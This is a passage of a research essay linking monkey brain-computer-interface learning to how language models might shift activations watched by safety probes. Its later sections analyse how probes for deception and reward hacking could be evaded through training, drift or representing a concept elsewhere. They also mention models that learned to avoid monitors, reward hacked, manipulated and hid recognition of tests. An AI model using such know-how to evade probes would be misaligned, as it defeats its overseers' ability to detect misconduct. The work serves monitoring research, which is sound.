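because v has length one. Every direction therefore moves at the same speed, η|x|² per step, however much or little the activity normally varies along it. The activity itself moves by η|x|²v, straight along the readout. In the three-neuron example, training would raise the difference between neurons 1 and 3 as fast as it would raise the first principal component, although no pattern in the plane could change that difference at all.

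The result is very different if only an earlier layer can change. Let h = W₂W₁x, with W₂ fixed. The score is now (W₂ᵀv)·(W₁x), so the same calculation applies with W₂ᵀv in place of v:

Δs = η|W₂ᵀv|²|x|²

If v is at right angles to everything W₂ can produce, W₂ᵀv is zero and training cannot move the score. Otherwise, how fast the score moves depends on how strongly W₂ drives activity along v. For example, suppose the two columns of W₂ are √12 times the first principal component of the three-neuron example and √6 times the second. If the two units in the earlier layer vary independently with a variance of 1, the activity has variances of 12 and 6 along those components, as before, and none along the third. The table gives the speeds as multiples of η|x|².

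| Score reads | Last layer trainable | Only the earlier layer trainable |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 1 | 12 |
| Second principal component | 1 | 6 |
| Neuron 1 alone | 1 | 5 |
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 3 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, the speeds in the last column equal the variances along each direction, so training an earlier layer reproduces the pattern in the monkeys. If both layers can change, their contributions to the speed add up to η(|W₁x|² + |W₂ᵀv|²|x|²). Activations still move faster along high-variance directions, but no direction has zero speed.

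A transformer usually falls under this last case. The final matrix in each feed-forward step writes directly to the residual stream, so if training can change that matrix at or below the layer a probe reads, it can shift activations there along any direction. Changes to later layers do not affect the probe's score on a given text.

The equal speeds also depend on plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method, which rescales the step for each weight. Adam's first step changes nearly every weight by about η, whatever the size of its derivative. With a trainable last layer, this raises the score by η(Σ|vᵢ|)(Σ|xⱼ|). The first sum is 1 for a readout of a single unit but 64 for a readout spread evenly over 4,096 units. The speed therefore varies with direction because readouts combine different numbers of units, not because of the variance along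 each direction.

Training the network on one input also affects its activity on others. With h = Wx, raising the score on x moves the activity on another input x′ by η(x·x′)v. To move the cursor up for one target and down for another, a monkey has to raise one score and lower the other, which widens the gap between them by η|x − x′|² per step. Training can shift a score on all inputs at once quite easily, but it takes longer to separate the scores of two inputs that the layer below represents similarly.

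### Learning from reward alone

To follow the gradient, a learner needs to know v. A monkey does not know its decoder, but it can try small variations and keep the ones that earn more juice. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, derived what such a learner does on average. In the simplest version of their model, random noise ξ varies the activity from trial to trial, so h = Wx + ξ, and the weights change by

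ΔW = η(R − R̄)ξxᵀ

where R is the reward and R̄ is its average. If a neuron happens to fire more than usual on a trial that earns more than usual, its active inputs get stronger.

Suppose the reward is simply the score. Then R − R̄ = v·ξ, and averaging over the noise gives ΔW = ηΣvxᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the noise. The score therefore rises by an average of

Δs = η(vᵀΣv)|x|²

The speed is now proportional to the noise variance along v. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the learner follows the true gradient on average. If there is no noise along v, the random variations don't affect the reward, so the learner learns nothing, even though the connections could produce the required pattern.

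Uneven noise also makes the activity move in the wrong direction, along Σv instead of v. If the noise had variances of 12, 6 and 0 along the three principal components, like the activity in the two-layer example, rewarding neuron 1 alone would change the three neurons' activities in the ratio 5 : −2 : 5. Neuron 3's activity would increase as much as neuron 1's, even though it contributes nothing to the reward.

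Σ describes only the variation between trials with the same input. An ordinary PCA of a recording also includes the differences between targets, so a direction could have a large variance in the recording but little of the variation that the learner can use.

Individual updates are also much more erratic than their average. With N units and equal noise in all directions, the useful part of a typical update makes up only 1/(N + 2) of its squared length, or about 2% for 50 units. The rest is random and has to cancel out over many trials. Portes and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 50 units for 1,500 trials when the networks had an estimate of the decoder, and for 15,000 trials when they had only the reward. In larger networks, learning from reward worked better when the noise had few dimensions. An animal may face the same trade-off, since exploring in only a few directions would speed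 up learning along them and prevent it along others.

Reinforcement learning in language models usually gets its variation from the words the model samples, not from noise in the activations. In the simplest form, the weights change by η(R − R̄) times the gradient of the log probability of the sampled text, which makes well-rewarded responses more likely. A score that is part of the reward affects learning only if it differs between the responses the model tries. If the score varies with the wording, the model can learn to write differently without changing how it processes any given text.

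### Learning which way to change

An animal might do better than blind trial and error by estimating how each neuron affects the cursor. If it uses an estimate m in place of v, the weights change by ηmxᵀ and the score rises by η(v·m)|x|², so learning depends on how well the estimate matches the decoder. In simulations by Portes and colleagues, networks learned reliably when the cosine between the two was above about 0.3.

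Feulner and Clopath argue that outside-manifold decoders are hard to learn because of this estimate. They simulated motor cortex with 800 neurons, trained it to move a cursor to six targets, and then scrambled the decoder as Sadtler and colleagues had. When they gave the network exact feedback on how each neuron should change to correct an error, it learned both kinds of decoder equally well, with about the same amount of change in its connections. We would expect this from the calculation for a trainable last layer, in which the network learns every direction at the same speed.

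The networks performed well with a new outside-manifold decoder even when they overlapped only about 40% with the directions it read. But when Feulner and Clopath added a moderate amount of noise to the feedback or sent it to only some of the neurons, within-manifold decoders became easier to learn than outside-manifold ones.

They then had the network itself estimate the feedback by comparing its activity with the cursor's movements. This worked for within-manifold decoders, and six trials gave almost as good an estimate as 50. It failed for outside-manifold decoders, and retraining with the resulting estimate did not restore cursor control.

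This happens because the network can observe only the part of the decoder v that its own activity already reaches, and it uses that part as its estimate of the whole. For a single score, regressing the activity on the score gives an estimate m proportional to Cv, where C is the covariance of the activity. If activity varies equally in every direction within the manifold and not at all outside it, Cv is proportional to v_in, the part of v within the manifold, and the cosine between m and v is |v_in|. A random direction among 800 neurons has about 10/800 of its squared length in a ten-dimensional manifold, so the cosine is about 0.11.

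The error also perpetuates itself, because an estimate in the manifold changes the connections in ways that keep activity there. This weakens a common argument that learning happens through the inputs. Golub and colleagues thought new connections within motor cortex would probably have altered the monkeys' repertoire. But in Feulner and Clopath's within-manifold simulations, the connections changed and reassociation still described the activity best.

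Some within-manifold decoders may also be harder than others because they lie partly outside the manifold. In the model, the decoders always read ten dimensions, but the activity of some simulated networks had fewer, so even a decoder classed as within-manifold could include directions outside it. For decoders between the two extremes, the estimate got steadily worse as the decoder turned away from the manifold.

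Feulner and Clopath also tried introducing a difficult decoder gradually, through three intermediate decoders. A network that started each step having learned the previous decoder from correct feedback could estimate the next one well enough to improve greatly. But when the network had to rely on its own estimates throughout, it fell further behind at every step, and the gradual approach did not help. Oby and colleagues' monkeys did learn outside-manifold decoders with gradual training, so this part of the model is incomplete. The monkeys may have formed better estimates, perhaps because they practiced for days at each stage, or they may have found new commands to send to motor cortex.

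### Larger changes or smaller gradients

Another explanation is that outside-manifold decoders require more rewiring. Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, built networks of 1,000 spiking neurons that held two values in memory. The connections had the form W = KΦ, where Φ reads the two values from the activity and K feeds them back to the neurons. The columns of K largely determine the manifold.

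To rotate the patterns within the manifold, they replaced K with KQ, where Q is a rotation or a swap of the two columns. The matching readout becomes QᵀΦ, so the new connections are

KQQᵀΦ = KΦ = W

and nothing has to change. To rotate the manifold itself, they shuffled the neurons with a table P, which turns W into PWPᵀ, generally a very different set of connections. Simulations with three methods of building such networks agreed with the algebra. The old and new connections were highly correlated after a swap within the manifold and almost uncorrelated after the neurons were shuffled.

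Feulner and Clopath attributed their disagreement with this result to how Wärnberg and Kumar introduced the new patterns. Replacing K changes the feedback inside the network, which alters its effective connections before any learning. When Feulner and Clopath repeated the simulation but kept K the same and changed only the required output, the connections changed little for either kind of perturbation. Their version is closer to the monkey experiment, which changed only the decoder. Wärnberg and Kumar's algebra also doesn't show how an animal learns a within-manifold decoder. If the connections stay the same, something else must change which pattern appears for each target, and the input is the obvious candidate.

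Other modelers attribute the difference to smaller gradients. Examples are Humphreys and colleagues (2022) in *BCI learning phenomena can be explained by gradient-based optimization* and Payeur, Orsborn and Lajoie (2023) in *Neural manifolds and gradient-based adaptation in neural-interface tasks*. For small changes, this explanation is closely related to larger rewiring, because the size of the smallest sufficient change, 1/|Jᵀv|, is the reciprocal of the gradient's length, |Jᵀv|.

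Recurrent circuits can have unequal gradients even when all their connections are trainable, because activity passes through the same connections repeatedly. Over two steps, with h₁ = Wh₀ and h₂ = Wh₁, the gradient of v·h₂ is

vh₁ᵀ + (Wᵀv)h₀ᵀ

The first term has the same size for every direction. The second term is larger for directions that the circuit drives strongly, as happens when only an earlier layer is trainable. The network would then learn outside-manifold decoders more slowly, but it could still learn them.

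The feedback-controlled networks described earlier learned both kinds of decoder equally well once their internal connections could change, which suggests that this difference can be too small to matter. The result held even at slower learning rates. The number of adjustable connections does not explain it, because the networks still learned both kinds equally well when the researchers let only about 800 numbers in the internal connections change, compared with 700 when the networks learned through their inputs.

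Activity reorganized much more in those networks than in the monkeys, which counts against this sort of rewiring as the explanation for learning within an hour or two. But the networks learned from noisy estimates of the true gradient, whereas Feulner and Clopath's model relied on a poor estimate of the decoder. The result is therefore stronger evidence against unrestricted rewiring than against rewiring guided by a poor estimate.

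Changing the connections cannot help if something else confines the activity. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, tested Feulner and Clopath's learning rule with correct feedback in networks whose activity they held in a fixed subspace. The rule failed to learn their signals, which it had not been designed to learn under such a restriction. In Godin and Thivierge's own model, the readout learns instead of the circuit. Its errors after a sudden change grew modestly when the readout turned 45 degrees away from the manifold, and more when it turned 90 degrees.

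### Looking for the learning rule in recordings

Because the experimenter knows the decoder D, recordings could show which learning rule a brain follows. For an error ε in the cursor's movement, Portes and colleagues predicted that learning will change activity along Mε if the brain uses an internal estimate M of how neurons affect the cursor, and along ΣDᵀε if it learns from reward alone. They compared these predictions with how the flow of activity changed in simulated networks. They could usually tell which rule had trained a network if M differed enough from the decoder.

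When the noise had very few dimensions, the test was unreliable for networks that used an internal estimate. It also failed when sensory feedback strongly drove the activity of networks that learned from reward. Low-dimensional noise and strong sensory feedback may both occur in motor cortex, so the test could be hardest to use there, where it is most needed.

Recordings from monkeys do not seem to fit a single rule. *Identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain machine interfaces* (2025) compared the changes that several rules predict with data from such experiments. The best account combined rules that use an internal model of the decoder with rules that do not, but part of the change fitted none of them. Re-aiming also makes the rules hard to tell apart, because it confines the changes to a small subspace where different rules make similar predictions.

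Measurements of the connections themselves give more support to rewiring within motor cortex. *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning* (Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues, 2025) models experiments that use light to map connections while animals learn to use an interface. Only models with plasticity inside motor cortex reproduced the measured changes. Like the reward rule above, the proposed rule combines activity on the two sides of a synapse with a third signal and approximately follows the gradient. This is evidence that local connections change during such learning, but not that they change fast enough to explain how monkeys adapt to a new cursor decoder in an hour.

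### Where fine-tuning moves a language model's activations

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a smaller and more specialized set of examples. If all the weights can change, the calculations above don't rule out any direction, so the training data largely determine which directions the activations move in.

Early results made fine-tuning look low-dimensional. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned the model RoBERTa by adjusting only 200 numbers, whose effects they spread randomly over all its weights. This reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a paraphrase-recognition test. Hu and colleagues (2021) built on the idea in *LoRA*, a method that freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition, BA, where B has only a few columns.

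A small addition to a layer's weights does not confine its activations to a subspace fixed in advance. Suppose the layer computes h = (W + BA)x, where W is fixed and B starts at zero. The first step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, can raise the output along any unit direction by the same amount, η|Ax|². If B has one column, the addition can shift the output along only one direction, which training determines.

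Later work also found that full fine-tuning does not stay low-dimensional on harder tasks. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics changed the weight matrices in 10 to 100 times as many dimensions as typical LoRA settings allow. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30% of the weights, yet the changes spanned nearly all the dimensions of each matrix. The 2020 result shows how little adjustment a simple task needs, but it is a poor guide to how many dimensions unrestricted training changes.

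Measuring activations before and after training provides more direct evidence. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up by contrasting prompts that encouraged a trait with prompts that discouraged it. They then fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets that either showed a trait openly or contained only flawed material, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems.

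The further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a trait's direction, the more strongly the model showed that trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Some of the flawed datasets caused shifts that nobody intended. Training can therefore move a readout a long way without rewarding that movement. However, the team chose these directions because they track behavior, so the correlations do not show how much of the total shift lies along them or whether other directions would have been harder to move.

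Chen and colleagues also reduced the shift by adding the trait's direction to the activations during training and removing it afterwards. The formula for a training step suggests why this works. If training aims for a score s*, each step is proportional to the remaining error, s* − s, where s is the current score. Adding the direction from outside moves s closer to s*, so the weights have less to learn.

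Fine-tuning on different datasets can shift a model's activations in a similar direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on narrow material such as bad medical advice. They took a direction from one fine-tuned model and removed it from the activations of others that had been trained on different datasets or with larger additions to their weights. This greatly reduced their malicious behavior too. All the models were fine-tuned from the same original model, so the shared direction probably reflects what that model had already learned as well as what the datasets had in common.

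Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on text unrelated to its training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that activations had shifted even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding a larger version of this shift made the models write text resembling their training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data made the shift much weaker, presumably because the model then had to keep its predictions accurate on text where the shift didn't help. Losey and colleagues' monkeys similarly kept a trace of a new decoder while using the familiar one. In the simple layer above, training on one input changes the response to another unless the two are at right angles.

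## What the findings predict about representations watched by safety probes

AI developers now use probes to monitor models that they also keep training. If the results on self-steering carry over, these models will be able to shift their activations much more easily along some of the directions the probes read than along others. Which directions are easier will depend on whether the model receives an instruction, a score, a reward or a gradient.

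### How developers use probes

Probes take little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. A developer can run a probe on every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes such a system for blocking cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's output into account.

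*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar system for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its second stage combines a probe with a classifier that reads the text, because the two make partly different mistakes. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

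At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues gave their Gemini probe two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts that score above the upper one count as attacks, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Flash handled only 8% of the prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

These systems monitor for misuse, in which the user tries to avoid detection. The LessWrong research roundup *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* notes that neither system addresses misalignment, including the possibility that reinforcement learning teaches a model to evade a probe. Self-steering matters most when a probe is meant to detect misconduct by the model itself.

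Developers have begun to use probes for this too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and human responders. According to the LessWrong post *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, OpenAI's probes read every token the model produces. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking (a model earning its reward by cheating) as it happens. Baldelli and colleagues cite *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) for deception.

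Some developers also read activations during training or before release. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card, the system flags transcripts in which an internal feature reaches its 99th percentile, and it found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate activations into text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these translations showed that it sometimes represented a conversation as a test without saying so.

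The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

### Predictions for each way of changing activity

The table applies the earlier results to a probe on a transformer's residual stream. In the last three rows, the probe's score is part of what training rewards.

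| How activity changes | Moves quickly | Moves slowly | Does not move | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, frozen weights | Directions for concepts the model can name, mostly upward | Directions without a name | Directions that earlier text cannot affect | Earlier text is the only route |
| Feedback, frozen weights | Strong directions that the scores make easy to identify | Weak or obscure directions | Directions that earlier text cannot affect | The model has to find the direction first |
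| Training on reward alone | Directions along which sampled responses differ a lot | Directions along which they differ little | Directions along which they do not differ | Reward carries information only about variation that occurs |
| Training with gradients through the probe | Most directions, whatever their variance | Directions the model needs for other tasks | Directions the trainable weights cannot reach | The gradient supplies the direction exactly |
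| Long or incremental training | Directions that already moved quickly | Directions that seemed fixed in short tests | None known | Small changes to the weights add up |

The first two rows have the most evidence. A safety probe usually detects a concept with a plain name, such as deception, so an instruction should easily raise the probe's score. Lowering the score should be harder, since most models told to avoid a concept only brought it back to its resting level. It should be harder still when the task calls for the concept, because a model that states a falsehood on purpose may need to represent what is true.

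Baldelli and colleagues' tests of safety monitors fit this prediction. No model learned to lower the monitors' scores, and three models' scores rose slightly when they were told to lower them, mostly when the instruction also named the concept. But the largest model tested had about 32 billion parameters, and larger models may do better. The prediction would fail if a model moved an obscure, low-variance direction on fixed text as far as it moved a named one.

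The prediction for reward alone depends on how the score varies among a model's responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for straying from the original model. In the simplest case, where the score s is the whole reward, the result of such training is to multiply the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(βs), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. For small β, the average score changes by about

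β × (variance of s among the responses)

If one probe's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and another's have a standard deviation of 1, the first will move a hundred times as far. PCA on a broad collection of text could rank the two probes in the opposite order, because a direction might vary greatly between cooking and law but hardly at all between two answers to the same legal question. Training on reward alone would move such a direction slowly.

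Because the variation comes from sampled words, the model's writing should change first, and its activations on a fixed text should change later and less. No experiment covered so far tests this. If a developer keeps the probe's score out of the reward, training does not directly push the score up or down, although it can still shift as a side effect of other changes. OpenAI's account of its monitoring includes a section on avoiding incentives for obfuscation or evasion.

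In the paper that introduced linear probes, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio wondered what would happen if training discouraged some layers from being useful to linear classifiers. They remarked that the probes would then no longer be "non-invasive". If training uses exact gradients and can change the layers that write to the residual stream, low variance gives a direction little protection.

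What can slow the movement is the rest of the training objective. Suppose that moving activity a distance Δ along the probe's direction improves the objective by λΔ but makes the model worse at its other tasks by ½κΔ². The best distance is then

Δ = λ/κ

where κ measures how much the other tasks depend on that direction. A direction with a hundred times the κ moves a hundredth as far. The later layers can adapt during training, however, so a value of κ measured beforehand will tend to overstate the protection.

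The last row follows from arithmetic. A direction that moves at a hundredth of the usual speed looks fixed in an hour-long experiment, but in about four days it moves as far as a usual direction does in an hour. The monkeys' learning of difficult decoders over several days suggests something similar, although nobody has shown that it was the same process running slowly. Gradual training should help only if the learner gets a useful signal at each stage. Fine-tuning has taught language models to avoid triggering activation monitors, which is evidence against any permanent barrier.

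### Choosing a direction for a probe

A developer who wants an accurate probe will tend to choose strong activity that is closely related to the concept, but this may be the activity that a model controls best, as it was in Li and colleagues' experiments. They also found that prompts aimed at other directions usually moved a high-variance component more than a prompt aimed at that component did. A probe's score along such a component can therefore change even when nobody is targeting it.

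A probe can still detect a concept well along a weak direction, because its accuracy depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. Suppose deception moves activity by 6 units along a strong direction whose standard deviation is 3, and by 0.4 units along a weak direction whose standard deviation is 0.2. In both cases the signal is two standard deviations. If the noise in the two directions is independent, a probe that combines them has a signal of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 standard deviations.

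The weak direction is also more sensitive to changes in the kind of text. If a new kind of text shifts activity by 0.5 units along both directions, the shift is a sixth of a standard deviation along the strong one, which hardly matters. Along the weak one it is 2.5 standard deviations, more than deception itself contributes. A probe on a weak direction could therefore resist deliberate control and still give unreliable scores on unfamiliar text. It is not yet known whether real safety concepts leave clear traces in weak directions at all.

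The safest direction for a probe to watch is one that text barely affects if the threat is prompts, or one that the model needs for other tasks if the threat is training. Accurate probes don't necessarily read directions that the model needs. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations, but that steering with them failed to correct the errors in all seven models tested. The steering may have been too crude, so this doesn't prove that the models make no use of those directions. But if a model's answers don't depend on a direction, training can change activity along it with little effect on those answers.

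How developers combine the scores of many tokens also affects how easily the combined score moves. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt, so some of their probes take the highest-scoring token instead. This should also make it harder for a model to steer its score down. If five of 100 tokens score 8 and the rest score 0, bringing four of the five down to 0 cuts the average by 80%, from 0.4 to 0.08, but leaves the maximum at 8. However, a single stray token can raise the maximum. Since models raise concepts more easily than they suppress them, a probe that uses the maximum should produce more false alarms and fewer misses.

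Adding a different kind of monitor may help more than finding a better direction for the probe. For example, a classifier that reads only the text will give the same output if a model changes its activations without changing its words.

### Three reasons a score can fall

A falling score may mean that the model has stopped representing the concept, that it represents the concept along other directions, or that the whole scale has shifted. To separate these, write the activity as

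h = μ + cδ

where μ is the average activity without the concept, δ is the change that the concept normally causes, and c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The probe's score is then

s = v·μ + b + c(v·δ)

so it can fall because c, v·δ or v·μ falls. The table gives an invented example in which the probe raises an alarm at 5.

| Situation | Score on ordinary text | Score on text that used to evoke the concept | Repair |
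|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 8 | |
| Concept no longer computed (c = 0) | 2 | 2 | None, if the behavior has stopped too |
| Concept represented elsewhere (v·δ falls to 1) | 2 | 3 | Fit a new probe |
| Score has drifted (v·μ falls by 4) | −2 | 4 | Lower the alarm threshold to 1 |

The alarm does not go off in any of the three changed models. After drift, the probe still separates the two kinds of text as well as before, and only the threshold is wrong. When the concept has moved, the probe separates them less well.

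If the model no longer computes the concept, the developer may have succeeded in removing the behavior. A model that has stopped deceiving people has less use for a representation of deception. But the behavior can also continue without the concept. A model trained to repeat a false claim might come to represent the claim as true, and a deception probe would then correctly not fire, even though users were still getting false information.

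Training a model to keep something out of its text does not necessarily remove it from its activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026) fine-tuned copies of a small model to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When the copies gave hints, an oracle trained only on the original model's activations named the secret word 93% of the time. Some of this success may come from the hints, since a good clue to "leaf" makes any reader think of leaves.

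The same experiment shows that a reader can fail while the concept stays in place. In one group of copies, the original oracle recovered the exact word in 94% of cases, but oracles trained on a copy with the same secret word recovered it in 35%. Linear probes could still find the word inside these oracles, so the oracles contained the information but did not output it. A fixed linear probe cannot develop this fault because its formula doesn't change, but developers who retrain a more elaborate reader on each new model need to check for it.

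Monitor scores can drift much more than any self-steering seen with fixed text. In Baldelli and colleagues' experiments, scores for a repeated sentence drifted by tens of points on a 100-point scale during a session, even when the feedback was random. Updating a model can also make its monitors out of date. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats this problem separately from how well monitors detect.

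A score can also fall because the probe never detected the intended concept. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* warns that a detector may fail to identify malicious content even with an AUC of 0.998 (a random positive example outscores a random negative one 99.8% of the time). If all the malicious examples in a dataset were computer code, for instance, a probe could reach that AUC by detecting code. Its score would then drop on a malicious request in plain English, even though the model had not changed.

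### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

The decoder experiments are a poor guide to training with gradients through a probe, because monkeys don't receive exact gradients. In Feulner and Clopath's simulations, exact feedback made both kinds of decoder equally learnable. The monkeys' failures therefore give no reason to expect a model trained through a probe to have similar difficulty learning. They are more relevant to learning from scores or rewards.

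Sadtler and colleagues recorded only a tiny sample of motor cortex, but researchers can read every entry of a language model's residual stream. They can also run the same text repeatedly, undo any change to the weights, and calculate directly how strongly an input moves a score. They still can't test every possible prompt, so a direction that looks unreachable may be reachable with text nobody has found.

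Because of biological noise, an animal that repeats the same command still produces small variations it can learn from. A language model that reads the same text with the same weights produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding differences. The animal results on exploration therefore apply to the range of responses a model samples, and predictions based on trial-to-trial noise in single neurons do not apply to language models.

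The model's activation space is larger than the monkey's, which has two opposite effects. With 10 controllable dimensions out of 90, moving the score along a typical random direction by 1 takes a movement of about 3. If a model could control 128 dimensions out of 4,096, the upper end of Li and colleagues' rough estimate, it would take about 5.7, so the score would be harder to move in the model than in the monkey. But developers fit probes to meaningful differences, so their directions are far from random. A space with 4,096 dimensions also has 4,095 at right angles to any one probe, which leaves a lot of room to represent a concept elsewhere.

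The largest difference may be that a language model reads its own output. The monkeys' hands hardly moved during the decoder experiments, but a model that writes freely can change its later activations through its choice of words. In the neurofeedback experiments, writing freely moved scores more than ten times as far as any control on fixed text. A model could change a probe's score this way if the probe reads the response or the reasoning before it. Kramár and colleagues' probes read only the user's prompt, which the model cannot rewrite.

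Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its extended thinking. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The test measured only control over text, and a model that controls its text well may not control its activations equally well when the text is fixed.

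## Experiments that would test the predictions

The predictions about language models rest partly on an analogy with monkeys, which learned to control decoders inside their intrinsic manifold more easily than decoders outside it. Baldelli and colleagues came closest to testing this analogy, but they did not match their readouts for difficulty or compare directions of high and low variance. A full test would measure how well a model learns to move two sets of readouts that are matched as closely as possible except for their position relative to the model's usual activity.

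The test does not need a safety monitor, because it measures how the geometry of a direction affects learning, whatever the direction means. Researchers can therefore use writing style, sentiment and random directions in an open model that serves no users. A formality readout can serve as the equivalent of the monkeys' intuitive decoder, because language models can already write more or less formally on request. Researchers can use sentiment to check that the setup works and random directions as the main comparison.

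### Estimating the subspace

The experiment should start with a model that has shown some control over its scores, because a model that cannot move any score will fail both inside and outside the subspace. Qwen3.5-27B is a reasonable choice, with readouts about two thirds of the way through its layers, where Baldelli and colleagues found most of the effect on fixed text.

They recorded their 20,000 reference sentences under the conditions of the task. The model "replied" with each sentence after 0, 5 or 20 earlier turns in which it had repeated the sentence and received random scores. This is worth copying, because activations in the middle of a long game may differ from those on a sentence alone, and the difference could be mistaken for movement outside the subspace. They also took at most one sentence from any document, which helps with cross-validation because sentences from the same document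 share a topic and would make the held-out data too easy to predict.

Averaging the activations over each sentence's tokens gives one vector per sentence. Researchers can then fit factor models with different numbers of dimensions to three quarters of the sentences and test them on the rest, as Sadtler and colleagues did with spike counts. With so many sentences, modeling even very weak patterns will improve the fit, so the best model may have very many dimensions. A sensible rule is to choose the smallest number of dimensions, k, whose held-out fit is within one standard error of the best, and to repeat the analysis with k/2 and 2k.

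Ordinary text produces some activity along every direction, so "outside" can only mean directions along which such text seldom produces much activity. A narrow sample of text could also miss directions that the model uses on other text. Researchers should therefore estimate a second subspace from dialogue, code and text in other languages, and drop any outside readout that has more than, say, a tenth of its squared length in that second subspace.

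Even then, the result would apply only to a flat subspace. According to *The geometry of cognition* (2026), the brain-computer interface studies showed that low-dimensional dynamics and the subspace containing them are stable, but this is not enough to identify a manifold.

### Crossing variance with controllability

If a model learns the readouts inside the subspace better, the reason could be their high variance or their high controllability, since the two often go together. Telling these explanations apart requires testing directions with high variance but low controllability, or the reverse.

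On a fixed sentence, only earlier text can change a model's activations. Researchers can measure controllability by placing the same sentence after many contexts, such as a recipe, a news story or a request for a cheerful tone, and recording how far the activity moves. The contexts contain no scores, so the measurement involves no learning. Let C be the covariance of activity across ordinary sentences, and K the covariance across contexts when the sentence stays the same. The controllability of a direction v, relative to its usual spread, is then

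λ = vᵀKv / vᵀCv

Here are two invented directions. The values in the last column apply if researchers rescale every score to a standard deviation of 21.5 points across sentences, roughly the scale Baldelli and colleagues used.

| Direction | Spread across sentences | Spread across contexts | λ | Effect of context on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.15 points |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10.75 points |

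B has only 1/400 of A's variance, but a change of context moves its score five times as far.

The solutions of Kv = λCv rank directions from most to least controllable. Researchers can solve it once inside the subspace and once outside it, then build readouts by mixing directions from the top half or the bottom half of each ranking. The solutions are uncorrelated across ordinary sentences, so the λ of a mixture lies between the highest and lowest λ of the directions in it. Picking the most extreme directions from noisy estimates exaggerates how extreme their λ is, so researchers need to measure λ again on new sentences and contexts.

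This gives four groups of readouts, for which the two explanations make different predictions:

| | High controllability | Low controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subspace | Both predict learning | Only variance predicts learning |
| Outside the subspace | Only controllability predicts learning | Neither predicts learning |

A few thousand contexts cannot show every effect that text can have. *When control meets large language models* (2026) similarly notes that even optimized prompts give only a lower bound on the outputs a model can reach.

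The network's derivatives can be used to partly check the predictions. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) treats a network as linear near one input, so a small change δx in the input changes the activity by Bδx. The diagonal of the controllability Gramian then gives each unit's squared sensitivity to the input. The squared sensitivity along a direction v is |Bᵀv|², which can be computed with one backward pass.

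Linear approximations of this kind can be accurate. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) nudged the activity of GPT-2 models at each layer and measured the effect on a final readout. They then compared how a linear model with 32 dimensions ranked the layers by effect with the measured ranking. In GPT-2-large, the rank correlation was at least 0.99 on every task shown. In the smallest GPT-2, it averaged about 0.77.

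However, they nudged only the last token and held the earlier ones fixed, which excludes the route that matters here. Researchers would have to nudge the earlier tokens instead. A slightly altered token vector doesn't correspond to any actual word. Researchers can therefore use the derivatives to find promising directions, but should use real contexts to decide which group a readout belongs to.

### Matching the readouts

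The readouts inside and outside the subspace should match in every other respect that might affect how hard they are to learn. The tolerances in this table are suggestions.

| Property | Rule |
|---|---|
| Score spread | The median is 50, and the 1st and 99th percentiles are 100 points apart |
| Starting score | Every session starts at 50 |
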